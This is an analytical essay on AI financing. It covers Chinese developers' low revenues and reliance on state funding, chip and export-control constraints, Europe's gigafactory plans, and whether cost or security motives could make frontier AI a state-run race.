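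Chinese developers have many users, but few of them pay much. MiniMax's apps had about 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, of whom 1.77 million paid, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7 percent. Many of these developers also publish their models' parameters, so any cloud company can sell the same model. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, and within three weeks 26 other companies were selling it. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 88 to 22 percent in 20 days. DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models.

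Revenue from AI laboratories covers less than 8 percent of what China's big technology firms are spending on AI infrastructure this year, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). The profits of their older businesses used to fill the gap, but Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had negative free cash flow of 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with positive 170 billion in 2025. Chinese AI companies have so far made little use of bonds, so they depend on bank loans and share sales.

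Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 9 billion in all of 2025, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Shareholders may not stay this generous. Stan reports that the STAR 50, China's closest equivalent to the Nasdaq, fell 43 percent between late July and late November.

DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, in its first round of outside funding, according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion and Tencent about 10 billion, so most of the money was private. The whole round would last less than two months at the rate OpenAI is spending on compute in 2026. Liang has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models".

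If the affordability argument holds anywhere, it should hold in China, which has capable developers, a rich state and not enough private money. State funds and related bodies provide about 25 percent of direct investment in AI, according to Bianews. In chips and servers the state's share is 47 percent, and banks, most of them state-owned, add another 14 percent. Yet the state has not taken over the frontier developers, and Rhodium Group expects that even a more aggressive state programme would spend mainly on chips.

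The supply of chips also helps explain this choice. For one Chinese developer to match OpenAI's $50 billion of compute this year, the state would have to provide about $39 billion, roughly 0.2 percent of China's output, even if all six firms gave that developer their entire revenue. But the developer could not spend the money, because it can't buy enough advanced chips. Liang told investors that the main limit on Chinese chips is now how many the factories can make, according to a summary of his leaked remarks in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). A state in that position gains more from a chip factory than from a bigger laboratory.

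Rhodium's Logan Wright, who co-wrote the report, disagrees with those who see chips as the main problem and thinks financing will probably matter more in the long run. Both views can be right if chips are the limit now and money becomes the limit once Chinese factories catch up. The affordability argument might then apply to China after all, though to its effort to close the gap and not to the frontier itself.

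Public money already influences Chinese developers that the state doesn't own. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes government guidance funds, which invest state capital in industries the government wants to promote. State investors have led some of the largest funding rounds in AI, and the terms of their investments help determine what companies build. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support had played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models, but they saw no guarantee that this support would continue.

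Europe has the same revenue problem on a smaller scale, and fewer large technology companies to cover it. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI, so the EU's seven gigafactories would together come to a little under one gigawatt, less than Anthropic alone probably had at the end of 2025. The EU's special envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15 percent of the world's computing capacity, according to *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (EUbusiness, November 2026). The world spends about $1 trillion a year, so a 15 percent share would cost about $150 billion a year, more than four times the whole gigafactory programme. Europe's public money can give its companies and researchers somewhere to work, but reaching the frontier would require private investors to supply most of the rest.

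### Copying the frontier

A country that doesn't need to be first can get close for much less, because its developers can skip some of the leader's exploration. As a rough rule,

follower's cost = final runs + share of exploration it must repeat × leader's exploration

If final training runs make up 10 percent of a leader's research compute, and a follower has to repeat those runs and a quarter of the rest, the follower pays about a third of what the leader paid. A third of OpenAI's 2025 spending on research compute would be about $3 billion. Europe could afford that from the gigafactory money, though the cost would rise each year as the leaders spent more.

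The quarter is an invented number, and Denain and Wu found the evidence on it inconclusive. The results that followers get are easier to measure. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best models with published parameters have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The gap is six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Liang puts China's overall lag at six to 18 months and blames limited compute more than a lack of talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*).

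Liang also said that DeepSeek was trying to catch up with the Americans using about a twentieth of their compute, with its own total equivalent to some 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. If he meant chips like the H100, OpenAI had about 85 times as many at the end of 2025, so he may have been comparing only the chips each side uses for training. Either way, a lag of months is a very good result for so little hardware.

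Copying saves less on RL and serving. A follower can learn from a rival which training methods work, but it still has to generate its own rollouts, and it needs chips to serve every customer. DeepSeek deals with this by using more than 70 percent of its compute for training, according to 张. Other companies run DeepSeek's published models for their own customers, so they pay for most of the serving and keep most of the revenue. Moonshot is trying to get a share of such revenue from its own models. The licence for its Kimi K3 model requires large companies that sell access to it to sign a commercial agreement, and Moonshot is reportedly asking American cloud companies for up to 30 percent of the revenue.

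Chinese developers could also get around the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. RL suits this arrangement because a laboratory could keep the update step at home and generate rollouts overseas. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

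The rule probably hurts developers that depend on RL more than an older ban on chip imports would suggest, because it cuts off the kind of compute that is easiest to use remotely. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Stan reports that Tencent and Alibaba have also warned that the rule will slow their growth in AI.

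The rule should do less to stop people outside China from using Chinese models, since a foreign company that runs a published model for its own customers isn't supplying compute to a Chinese one. But it will make it harder for Chinese developers to serve foreign customers themselves and keep the income. The rule therefore limits both research and revenue, and it makes developers more dependent on Chinese chips, where the state and its banks already provide most of the investment. If China's frontier does become a state project, American export policy may have done more to cause it than the cost of a training run.

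### When public money would decide the matter

Even in the United States, public money would be decisive if developers could not sell what they built. Anthropic lost sales of its two best models for 19 days in June 2026, with little effect on its accounts. A permanent ban on selling new models would do more harm, because open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months in general capability. The company could keep selling its older models for a while, and a ban that covered every American developer would at least stop them from undercutting one another, but within half a year customers could get something as good elsewhere, often for less.

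A government that imposed such a ban and still wanted progress would have to pay for that progress itself. Anthropic and OpenAI are spending on compute at a combined rate of around $90 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of US output, a smaller share than the Manhattan Project took at its peak. If both companies' spending kept growing at its present rate, the total would reach about 1 percent of output in 2027, a larger share than Apollo's. Congress might well fund the first year and refuse to fund the second. A frontier that depended on public money would therefore probably advance more slowly than one that depends on sales, unless the government compensated by putting all the compute into one programme. Only states would then compete, because companies would have no reason to.

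The effect of a collapse in revenue is less clear-cut. Anthropic could pay its bills for a couple of years on half its present sales. If it or OpenAI failed, their chips would still exist, and a glut would make them cheap. Google and Meta have advertising income and could keep training models, though their free cash flow has shrunk too. Continued growth in compute at the old pace would depend on public money, but the frontier would stay in private hands if no government stepped in. A state could, however, use the glut to buy or rent a huge amount of compute at a discount. Rival governments would then have good reason to do the same, which makes a crash one of the more plausible ways for a commercial race to turn into one between states.

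The affordability argument is strongest for a security project that would never earn anything. Renting the 27 million chips in Epoch AI's national project for 100 days would cost about $130 billion at $2 a chip-hour, more than the Manhattan Project's most expensive year. The run would be about 600 times the size of Grok 4's. A company could justify the expense only if it expected enormous sales, and nobody has shown that there would be any. A government that wanted to keep such a model secret for defence or intelligence would have to pay for all of it. Other governments might then feel they had to follow, even if companies everywhere were still making money from ordinary models.

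### States that step in for other reasons

Governments are already getting more involved in AI, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with companies running out of money. In 2025 the US government invested $8.9 billion in Intel for a 9.9 percent stake, according to S&P Global (2026). It wanted an American chip manufacturer, and Intel does not build frontier models. The EU says it is spending for the sake of technological sovereignty. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on relations with China made a "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme its top recommendation in order to win a race, as Epoch AI notes.

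Such moves are better evidence that governments care who controls frontier AI than that companies can no longer afford it, though people often cite them for the second point. The difference matters for how a race between states would begin. If cost drove companies out, everyone would have a year or two of warning as developers cut their research, missed payments to suppliers and asked for subsidies. A takeover for security reasons could happen in a month, while the companies were profitable and growing. Their ability to pay would not protect them, and might even make them more attractive targets, since a government could take control of a frontier developer without having to fund it from nothing.

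Export controls and government stakes in chip makers have produced a mix of corporate and state competition. Companies still compete for customers and pay for the models, while governments compete over who gets chips and electricity. American and Chinese developers are already in this position. In the United States, the cost of frontier compute has contributed very little to this, and as long as sales cover most of that cost, the government can influence the race without funding frontier development itself.
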